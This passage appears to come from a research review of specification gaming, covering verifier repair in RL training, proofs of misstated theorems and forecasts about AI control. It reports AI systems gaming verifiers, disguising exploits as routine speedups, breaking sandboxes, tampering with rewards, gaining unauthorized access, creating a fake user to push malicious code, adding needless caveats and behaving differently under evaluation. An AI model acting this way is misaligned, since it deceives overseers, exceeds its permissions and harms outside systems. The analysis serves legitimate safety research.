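The Tencent team first trained a small language model on 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 exploits, so it could already exploit weak verifiers. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 256 programming tasks with eight kinds of weak verifier. During this stage, a program flagged suspicious passes, such as those where a solution changed the test files or behaved differently in a clean copy of the environment. A larger model then wrote a repair to the verifier, which took effect only if it blocked the exploit and still accepted known good solutions. The system could also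 copy the repair to similar tasks.

The table compares this with other treatments. Cheating is the share of training attempts that passed the verifier with a wrong solution. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the trained model solved correctly at least once in eight tries. That share was 24.2% before the reinforcement learning.

| Treatment | Cheating in training | New tasks solved |
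|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Repair once before training, task by task | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair once before training, copying repairs to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, task by task | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, copying repairs to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |
| Penalty for answers whose text looks like cheating | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty for cheating detected by running the code | 0.14% | 38.3% |

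The model learned to cheat with faulty verifiers and got no better at programming, but with repaired ones it almost never cheated and solved about twice as many new tasks. Since the learner and algorithm were the same, the difference came from the specification. This is the strongest experimental evidence that specification gaming reveals a property of human specifiers, although it comes from one small model and from verifier flaws that the researchers had largely built in.

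Repairing each task once before training failed because the repairing model found an opening in only nine of the 256 tasks. Copying its repairs to similar tasks raised the number of repaired tasks to 192, which kept cheating rare. Repairing during training worked even without copying, because the agent exposed the openings as it learned. On these tasks, a wide enough repair beforehand stopped the cheating just as well as repair during training, though Lu and colleagues emphasize that specifiers need to repair as the agent improves. The difference in new tasks solved, 46.7% against 41.7%, is within the margin of error.

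The case for repairing along the way is stronger on another 32 tasks, whose verifiers were already isolated but tested only two or three examples. On one of these, the example inputs were 3 and 7, and the right answer to both was 1. The agent learned to answer 1 for every number one less than a power of two, but the right answer for 15 is 5. Isolating the verifier doesn't prevent this kind of exploit. When the system compared the agents' answers on new inputs and added tests where they disagreed, cheating on these tasks fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

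Some ways of improving a specification are much worse than others. One penalty used a language model to read the agent's reasoning and code, and removed the reward if they looked like cheating. The verifier could still be exploited, so the agent gained by hiding the exploit, and it learned to describe one as a routine speedup. A penalty based on running the code was much harder to fool, but it also removed the reward from slow, honest solutions.

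Sometimes a single repair to the specification stops an exploit. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, trained an agent at Meta with a verifier that relied partly on a language model's judgment. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which made the judge wrongly accept them. The team added a general check on the style of answers, and the exploit stopped in follow-up runs. They report no rates and describe no search for subtler exploits.

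Lu and colleagues also tested late repairs. They took a model that had already learned to cheat under the penalty on suspicious text and trained it for 80 more steps while the system repaired its verifiers. The repairs removed the reward for cheating on the training tasks, and cheating on those tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But on new tasks with unrepaired verifiers, the model still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts.

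## Specifications written by experts with time and money

Most of the classic examples of faulty specifications came from research projects where mistakes had minor consequences. If care, skill and money can close the gaps in specifications, they should have done so in fields where specialists spend months on a single one and errors do serious harm, such as verified software, formal mathematics and contract law.

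### Proved software with unproved edges

In formal verification, programmers write down exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does so, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, the proof covers every possible input. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three systems built this way. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, range from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code. All three keep copies of data on several computers, which is hard to program because any machine can crash and any message can be lost.

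The team spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols (the rules by which the machines agree on the data) | 0 | |
| Unproved code linking the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two of the three could make the checker accept incorrect programs |
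| Specifications | 2 | A check in Chapar tested something already known to be true, so it could never fail |

The proofs prevented protocol bugs, which are common in mature systems without proofs. The bugs that remained came from the proofs' assumptions. Chapar's protocol assumes a reliable network, for example, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. IronFleet had the least unproved code and no bugs in the linking layer, which suggests that extending the proofs helps. The team's testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

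One of the specification bugs shows what an optimizer might do with such a gap. IronFleet's server recognizes requests it has already handled, so if a customer's computer resends an order to withdraw \$100 because the reply went missing, the account should lose only \$100. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program because the specification didn't require the feature. The developers replied that they had known this, and that as they understood the technical term for their guarantee, it did not include handling each request only once. They then added a comment to the code to make this clear.

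IronFleet's programmers wanted a working server, so they included the feature even though the program would have passed the verifier without it. An optimizer rewarded for fast code that passes the verifier would have no reason to keep it. The specification was adequate partly because people who shared its purpose wrote the program.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend breaking a verified program on purpose to see whether the verifier detects the error, much as the benchmark auditors later used AI attackers. Their sample was small, and all three systems were research prototypes.

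### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics should be the best case for a specifier. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person states a theorem and a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proposed proof. Even Wang and Huang accept that this kind of checking could be complete.

Researchers have also made checkers hard to cheat. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test built from 68 open problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its verifier blocks six kinds of attack, such as redefining a term so that a conjecture becomes trivial. But someone has to translate each problem from ordinary language into Lean, and no proof can show that the translation matches what the mathematician meant.

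AI provers have settled the wrong version of a problem several times. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports three cases involving AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a fourth, involving the prover Aristotle.

| Problem | What the prover settled first | What mathematicians wanted | What happened next |
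|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 125 | A version about natural density | Lower density | The prover settled the amended version too |
| Erdős 741, part (i) | A version about natural density | Upper density | The prover settled the amended version; a third reading is still open |
| Problem 57 on Ben Green's list | A version about real-valued functions | Complex-valued functions | A numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the prover proved that it works |
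| Erdős 728 | One reading of a vague question | Unclear at the time | The problem now counts as fully solved |

The first two cases depend on the meaning of "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as $N$ grows, of the share of numbers up to $N$ that belong to the set. For even numbers it is one half. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 have no natural density, because their share keeps swinging between about 11% and 56%. The lower density is the bottom of that range and the upper density is the top. If a problem just says "density", a prover may be able to settle it by finding a set that has no natural density, which tells mathematicians little about what they wanted to know.

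DeepMind maintains the collection from which AlphaProof Nexus took its Erdős problems, and people with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on that collection, reports that contributors have repaired 291 misstatements. That is about 4% of the 7,559 statements now in the collection, and it includes only the errors somebody noticed. In 48% of these cases, the formal version misrepresented a clear original. Others came from conventions that mathematicians leave unstated, or from the original text.

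An audit of 100 statements from the collection, all solved problems or supporting facts rather than open conjectures, gives a better rate. At least 14 did not match their source's meaning. Of these, seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended, which is the fault a prover could exploit.

The rate of misstatement depends on the kind of mathematics. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which need few definitions. An AI system had written the formal versions, and human reviewers found no misstatements in the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus solved. Claude Opus 4.8 later solved 147, but a second checking program rejected five of the solutions because the formal statements had a defect.

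Faults like these don't require deep subject matter. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that a missing pair of parentheses made one theorem unprovable in a standard set of competition problems. Another problem gave provers three assumptions that the human contestants didn't have. *h1* (2026), a paper on a prover, reports that the formal statements of two graph theory conjectures had to be repaired before they were proved. One measured a property of a graph when the conjecture was about the graph's complement, which connects exactly the pairs of points that the original leaves unconnected.

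Even if few statements are wrong, many of the solved ones can be, because weakened statements are easier to prove. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are weaker than intended, as in the audit, and a prover solves 21 of those 30 (70%). If it also solves 2.5% of the other 970, roughly AlphaProof Nexus's rate on the Erdős problems, that adds 24. Nearly half of the 45 solved statements would then be weaker than intended.

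A stronger prover could solve 44% of the faithful statements, as Claude Fable 5 did on a sample of the whole-number conjectures. It would then have solved 427 faithful statements. Even if it also solved all 30 weak statements, they would make up less than 7% of the total. In this example, a stronger optimizer exploits more faulty statements, but they are a smaller share of the statements it solves.

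DeepMind's experience fits the first half of this calculation. Its staff regularly run provers over the whole collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals misstatements. The team uses these runs to find errors, so the search that exploits a faulty statement also helps to repair it. Provers do not always exploit such faults. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 included an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it.

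Even a faithful translation can leave the status of a problem unclear. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős statements, and DeepMind's experts confirmed that all nine were faithful. Adamczewski and Bloom count these as seven problems, of which only four are unambiguously settled. Some of the others were variants, or parts of problems that are still open. When a problem had several readings, Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose the one closest to its spirit for the new test, which was usually the hardest.

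### The million-dollar question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered \$1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. One is whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by becoming infinitely fast at some point. Charles Fefferman, a leading mathematician, wrote the official statement, which lists four alternatives and accepts a proof of any one of them. In alternatives A and B, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In C and D, the flow can break down, but an outside force is allowed.

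A and C could therefore both be true if only a carefully designed force can make the flow break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of C and D. It used the formal statement from DeepMind's collection almost unchanged, so the translation into formal language did not cause the dispute that followed. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), the journalist Howlett called the result a loophole, because most experts think of the problem without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem was not. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a contrived force.

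But it would be a stretch to call this specification gaming. Fefferman wrote alternative C deliberately, and he was thrilled by the solution, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had worked on forced breakdowns for years, and Córdoba argues that every fluid we know of is under some force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company gave A and B to one group of its AI agents and C and D to another, so the agents did not have to discover the easier route. The company says it will not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

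An amateur version of the same problem had a cruder fault. In January 2026, users of Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for people who work with Lean, examined a formal statement that required a solution's lifetime to be both an ordinary number and infinite. No solution could meet that condition, so anyone could have "proved" in a few lines that smooth solutions don't exist. The experts' statement did not have this fault, and the remaining dispute is among mathematicians, over which question they wanted answered.

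### Why good lawyers leave gaps

Economists and legal scholars have long studied how one person can get another to pursue a goal. In theory, the ideal tool is a complete contract, which fixes what each side owes in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to pay \$200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. It looks complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

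Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons why contracts stay incomplete and argue that rewards are faulty for similar reasons. Earlier cases of specification gaming fit the list well.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | Nobody mentions the hurricane | Nobody expected a hallucinating character to "see" the Oracle in *NetHack* |
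| Covering more cases costs too much | A lawyer leaves out a rare event | OpenAI reused the scores of existing games instead of writing hundreds of rewards |
| The enforcer can't observe the facts | A court can't tell how hard someone tried | One camera angle couldn't show whether the robot hand had grasped the object |
| The parties expect to revise it | They renegotiate when they know more | Whidden raised the novelty threshold after watching the *Pokémon* agent |

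More money helps most with foreseeing what could happen and writing it into the contract, because better lawyers do more of both. But they can't help a court verify something that left no evidence, and revising a contract later can be wiser than guessing now.

Leaving a gap can also be the right decision. Suppose a clause costs \$500 to draft and covers an event that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost the client \$100,000. The clause is worth \$100 on average, so a good lawyer leaves it out. But this calculation assumes the event happens by accident. If the other side can cause it and profits from doing so, the chance is close to one and the clause is worth nearly \$100,000. The same gap can therefore be much more expensive when someone is looking for it, which is the strongest point in favour of the optimizer reading here.

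Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They accept that some cases are simple drafting errors but find those less interesting. Their argument is an analogy with contracts, and it doesn't measure how many gaps remain after careful drafting or how much harm they do. A contract for peas, for example, may need only two more clauses to be good enough for almost every buyer.

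### People who game a measure

People also exploit gaps in specifications. The management scholar Steven Kerr observes in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995) that people find out what an organization rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else.

One of his cases compares two wars, as Stollak (2012), in *Politics and Work*, recounts. In the Second World War, American soldiers went home after victory. In Vietnam, they went home at the end of a tour of duty, usually a year, whether or not the war was going well. Soldiers in both wars wanted to get home, and their commanders wanted to win. In the first war, winning was the way home. A soldier in Vietnam with two weeks left could do almost nothing to win the war by going on a dangerous patrol, and the patrol would not bring the return date any closer. The surest way to collect the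 reward was to stay out of danger. (The case illustrates an incentive but doesn't measure its effect, since the two wars differed in many other ways.)

Universities have a similar problem. *on folly of universities* (2013), a blog post about Kerr's article, repeats his complaint that society hopes professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research. Holmström and Milgrom modelled this shift toward measured work. A page from Ohio State University's Fisher College of Business describes a case in which employees set the goals that determine their own raises, which gives them a reason to set weaker goals.

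People also game specifications, even when they understand what others want. The boat in CoastRunners had no information about finishing the race except the points, but the soldier knew that the army wanted victory, and professors know that students want good teaching. An AI system that understands the intended objective may therefore still game the score.

People also face restraints that a written reward does not impose. A farmer who delivers rotten peas has kept the literal promise, but a court can read an implied term into the contract, neighbours may disapprove and the buyer can go elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work largely because law and culture fill their gaps. They want AI researchers to build systems that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what a community would take an instruction to include.

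Ordinary reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a court. If a verifier accepts rotten peas, the agent earns the full reward each time it delivers them, and training reinforces the behaviour. Language models may have learned some norms from human writing, which could be why a plain instruction not to use an exploit reduced gaming in most of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested.

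## What each reading implies for forecasts

On the specifier reading, a developer could reasonably train much stronger systems and improve the environments along the way. On the optimizer reading, the developer also needs some other protection, such as limits on what a system can access or a slower pace of training. Developers have to choose between these plans before anyone knows which reading is right.

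Neither reading gives a forecast by itself. In the toy model of random search, gaming depends on whether search grows faster than specifications improve, so a forecaster has to estimate both rates. The table starts with a search of 1,000 candidates, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit that outscores all honest work. It then shows three made-up scenarios for how these numbers change with each new generation of models.

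| Forecast | Search grows per generation | Share of exploits falls per generation | Gaming now | After one generation | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications improve faster | 3 times | 10 times | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| The two keep pace | 10 times | 10 times | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Search improves faster | 10 times | 3 times | 10% | 28% | 98% |

Specifications improve a great deal in all three rows, including the last, where the share of exploits falls by a factor of 27 over three generations but gaming still becomes almost certain. So a developer who points to cleaner environments has given only part of the information a forecast needs.

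The number of gamed tasks can also rise while the rate falls. Suppose AI systems do 1,000 tasks today and 100,000 after three generations. In the most favourable row, the number of gamed tasks rises from about 95 to 270, although the rate falls by a factor of 35.

### What each forecast assumes

The forecast that specifications will improve faster assumes that tests can reveal most faults before they do harm, that developers will pay for those tests, and that repairs made against today's models will hold against later ones. The hardening experiments support much of this, since a few cheap repairs removed most exploits and a weaker model's repairs held up well against stronger attackers. Zeng and colleagues suggest running their attack-and-repair loop throughout training, so that repairs keep up with the model's growing ability. But their later rounds removed far fewer exploits than their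 early ones, and a steady tenfold improvement per generation would require later rounds to remove more.

Krakovna and colleagues say that people's ability to specify tasks needs to keep pace with agents' ability to find novel solutions, but they don't predict that it will. They expect specification to get harder, partly because tasks will become more complex. Someone who specifies a system for managing city traffic might assume, without noticing, that the routing software has no security holes. Wrong assumptions like this become more likely when a task is too complex for anyone to consider every detail. The share of exploits can therefore rise as tasks get harder, and specifiers have to work to hold it steady.

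Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's attempt to keep pace. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 for a long time before it noticed the model gaming its rewards. It then built monitoring tools, which grew from a few programs that flagged suspicious behaviour into an automated review of every training environment. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a person had to rule on each flag. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and put them back only after repairs.

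The company fell behind here despite its wealth and motivation, which seems to favour the optimizer reading, but the immediate cause was its decision to make environments faster than it could review them. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These are specifier faults, though other developers under the same competitive pressure will probably repeat them.

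AI assistance could relieve the shortage of reviewers, but somebody still has to specify what the assistant should achieve. Anthropic has had Claude develop methods for correcting alignment failures in other models, with encouraging results. The company notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks, and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. It also did not test whether the corrections survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, when new gaming would be likely to appear.

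The forecast that search will improve faster than specifications depends on each round of cleaning a specification being harder than the last, while stronger models keep finding behaviours that nobody tested. Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models have not removed the old failures and can "supercharge" them. This forecast is most plausible where nobody can check the result.

### Tasks with a cheap, correct check

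Some tasks, such as Go, have a check that is easy to run and correct. Formal proofs are nearly as easy to check reliably, once the statement is correct. On such tasks, Dharna and colleagues expect well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and scientific judgment to turn the inventiveness that produces exploits into discoveries. The environment must also be closed, as the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield showed.

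Other tasks depend on the judgment of a person or a learned model. Krakovna and colleagues note that recognizing a good outcome is often easier than defining one, which is the main argument for using judges. This advantage may be enough for a long time. A person who can't write a formula for a good summary can still spot a bad one, and extra feedback can correct a reward model when an agent begins to exploit it.

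A training run at Anthropic shows how a sensible reward for a hard-to-define quality can go wrong. The company rewarded honest answers to encourage honesty in a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the model learned to add too many disclaimers and caveats. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, because some of its training environments had mentioned one and the habit had spread.

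To check a model's honesty, a grader would have to establish what the model knew and whether it conveyed that fairly. Counting caveats is much easier, and the count correlates with honesty up to a point. This resembles the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured with learned rewards.

Judges are also weaker than a rule for scoring Go because the work they judge can change them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine that the traffic system earns its reward from satisfied users. It could satisfy them by giving better directions or by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach, and their ratings could not show which it had done.

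The gap between judge and worker may also widen. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The comparison is a little too pessimistic for tasks whose results are easy to check, because a child can see who has won a race without being able to run it. It fits a long legal strategy or a plan for medical research, where the judge has to follow the reasoning or wait years for the result.

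Many useful tasks lie between these extremes. For example, tests can check some of a program's behaviour with little effort, but a reviewer has to check the rest. For such tasks, a forecaster should ask how much of what the specifier wants can be checked this easily, and whether that share is growing.

### Failures that people can repair and failures they can't

The same gaming rate can be harmless in one setting and intolerable in another. The lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list was 0.8%. At that rate, a system that does 100 independent tasks has a 55% chance of gaming at least one. If the tasks are programming exercises, somebody notices the bad answer and repeats the task. The failure even helps, because it reveals a flaw in the specification that the specifier can fix.

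If any gamed task could cause an irreversible accident, the specifier needs a far lower rate. To keep the chance of even one failure in 10,000 tasks below 1%, the rate has to be about one in a million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, takes about three million tests in a row without a failure. Those tests also have to resemble real use closely enough for the result to carry over.

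Anthropic's 2026 record includes a failure that could be repaired and some that were much harder to repair. In February, staff noticed the model's notes to "the reviewer" and went back to a copy saved before it had learned to write them. They lost three days of training and changed the environments before continuing.

The other failures happened during cybersecurity tests, when Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it open. Restoring a saved copy cannot undo a break-in at another company. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Failures can be repaired only if someone notices them, and Anthropic did not begin searching for such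 incidents until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The table combines the two distinctions.

| | People can notice and repair a failure | One failure is very costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap, correct check** | Board games, proofs of well-stated theorems: gaming should become rare | Control of a fusion reactor: the check is correct, but it may come after the damage |
| **Judged by people or learned models** | Summaries, customer service: gaming persists, and feedback keeps correcting it | AI systems that supervise other AI systems, advice on national security: the optimizer reading matters most |

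Dharna and colleagues mention fusion reactors for a similar reason, after describing a cleaning robot that hides clutter in the wrong cabinets. Reactor operators would train a control system in a simulator rather than test it by letting it fail, which brings back the problem of a slightly wrong model of the world. A specifier can lower the stakes in that box by adding independent safety systems, so that a failure ends in a shutdown. This moves the task to the left-hand column without improving the reward.

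### What forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, the first author of the paper on the simulated robot hand, has given one of the most alarming forecasts. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one citizen could stop the US military.

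Field reports the lecturers' argument that training on people's ratings rewards a high score and does not teach a system to help, and that systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano added in a later lecture that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they believe an evaluator wants. If so, the test results that specifiers use to make repairs become less informative as models improve.

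However, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano expects that repairing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) under control. He thus accepts something like the specifier reading for the near future and the optimizer reading for later. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, so the period in which repairs suffice could be short.

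Besides gaming, his takeover estimate depends on how fast AI advances, whether thieves can steal the models, and whether companies and governments would react in time, so it should not be read as a forecast of gaming rates. A reader could accept everything he argues about graders and still reject the three-year timeline.

One of Christiano's examples fits either reading. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainer pushed back, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. Christiano presented the agent as a system that would do almost anything to complete its task. Anthropic hypothesizes that the incidents of 2026, including this one, came at least partly from faulty training environments that it had failed to remove.

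Anthropic tested that hypothesis by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had gamed or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of the company's released models behaved far less badly.

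The comparison with the untrained version is strong evidence that faulty training environments cause serious misbehaviour well beyond their own tasks. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary training, where sound environments outnumber faulty ones. Anthropic also has an interest in crediting its own quality control, and it says only that it suspects these efforts prevented worse incidents.

Anthropic believes that investing in environments works, and it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove the bad ones. But in September it wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It wants alignment and security to mature faster than capabilities, and supports a coordinated, verifiable way for the industry to control its pace. It would have less reason to ask for this if it expected better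 specifications to be enough.

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, separates present and future systems much as Christiano does. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. On this view, a year of low gaming rates is weak evidence about how models will behave once they can do things their judges can't follow.

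Hadshar's more cautious 2023 review found strong evidence that AI systems will game specifications to some degree, but no evidence about whether the gaming will become extreme enough to threaten humanity. A faulty goal can cause large-scale harm only if it is subtle enough that people still deploy the system in an important role, yet leads to behaviour far from what they intended. This complicates the optimistic forecast, because people remove the obvious faults first, so the average gaming rate can fall while the faults they are least likely to notice remain.

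Hadshar also interviewed six AI researchers who work on existential risk, none of them sceptics. Several said examples from existing systems play only a small part in their concern. Krakovna guessed that conceptual arguments deserved about 60% of the weight and examples 40%, and said she was pulling the figure out of the air. Forecasters who reason this way won't change their minds much if next year's catalogue of exploits is shorter.

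LeCun's 2019 argument is still the clearest statement of the optimistic forecast. He argued that people notice bad objectives, correct them and can build machines to help. Zeng and colleagues make a more limited optimistic forecast, supported by data. They expect today's models to be able to prepare environments for stronger ones, and they suggest that hardened verifiers would make rewards more faithful to the intended task. They have not yet tried this during training, though the Tencent team's repairs worked during training for one small model.

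Much of this disagreement comes from having different kinds of task in mind. LeCun's example was an advertising business that could observe harm and change course. Christiano has in mind a system that outwits its judges and can't be switched off afterwards. The programming tasks that Zeng and colleagues repaired have verifiers that a developer can inspect and rerun as often as needed.

### Observations that would change a forecast

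The most useful measurement would be how the gaming rate changes with spending on environments. Suppose a developer finds that a model games 8% of tasks when it spends \$1 on hardening each one, 2% at \$10 and 0.5% at \$100. Each tenfold increase in spending divides gaming by four, which supports the specifier reading. If the rates are instead 8%, 5% and 4.8%, more spending has nearly stopped helping, and the limit must be something money can't easily buy, such as a better view of the outcome.

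The developer would then repeat the measurement with the next model. If the same spending achieves the same rates, specifications are at least keeping pace with the models. If \$100 now achieves a rate of 3% instead of 0.5%, the budget has to grow with every generation, and a forecaster has to estimate how long anyone will keep increasing it.

A test of whether spending more on an environment reduces gaming would have to assign the spending at random. Developers tend to spend more on environments that look easy to exploit, so a simple comparison could show the most gaming in the most expensive environments even if the spending reduced it.

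Anthropic could publish part of this from its own records. The share of environments it flagged in April is only one data point. Publishing that share for each generation, along with the number of environments, the cost of review and the number of wrongly dismissed warnings, would show whether the company is making progress or falling behind.

Outsiders could also test how long a repair lasts by attacking the hardened Terminal Bench verifiers, unchanged, with each new model. After hardening, unaided attacks on the Terminal Bench tasks succeeded 12.1% of the time for Claude Opus 5, 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates that stay near 10% for two or three model generations would favour the specifier reading. A jump to 40% would suggest that repairs hold only against attackers not much stronger than those already tested.

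The time between an exploit's first appearance and its discovery is also worth tracking. Anthropic was able to rewind a training run after a delay of a few days, but a delay of three months allowed further break-ins. A growing delay would be bad news even if the gaming rate were falling, because people can't repair a specification after a failure until they notice the failure.

Forecasters should also look at tasks that have no honest solution, where skill alone can't keep the cheating rate low. Anthropic has added a cybersecurity exercise of this kind to its pre-release checks, in which a misconfigured target leaves the model no permitted way to win. If stronger models increasingly stop and report the problem, their good behaviour on solvable tasks is less likely to be only a by-product of skill.

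All these measurements become less useful if models behave differently when they detect a test. A forecaster could compare the rate of specification gaming in tests with the rate in records of ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of evaluation. If the gap between the two rates grows from one generation to the next, a falling rate in tests would no longer be evidence that specifications are improving.
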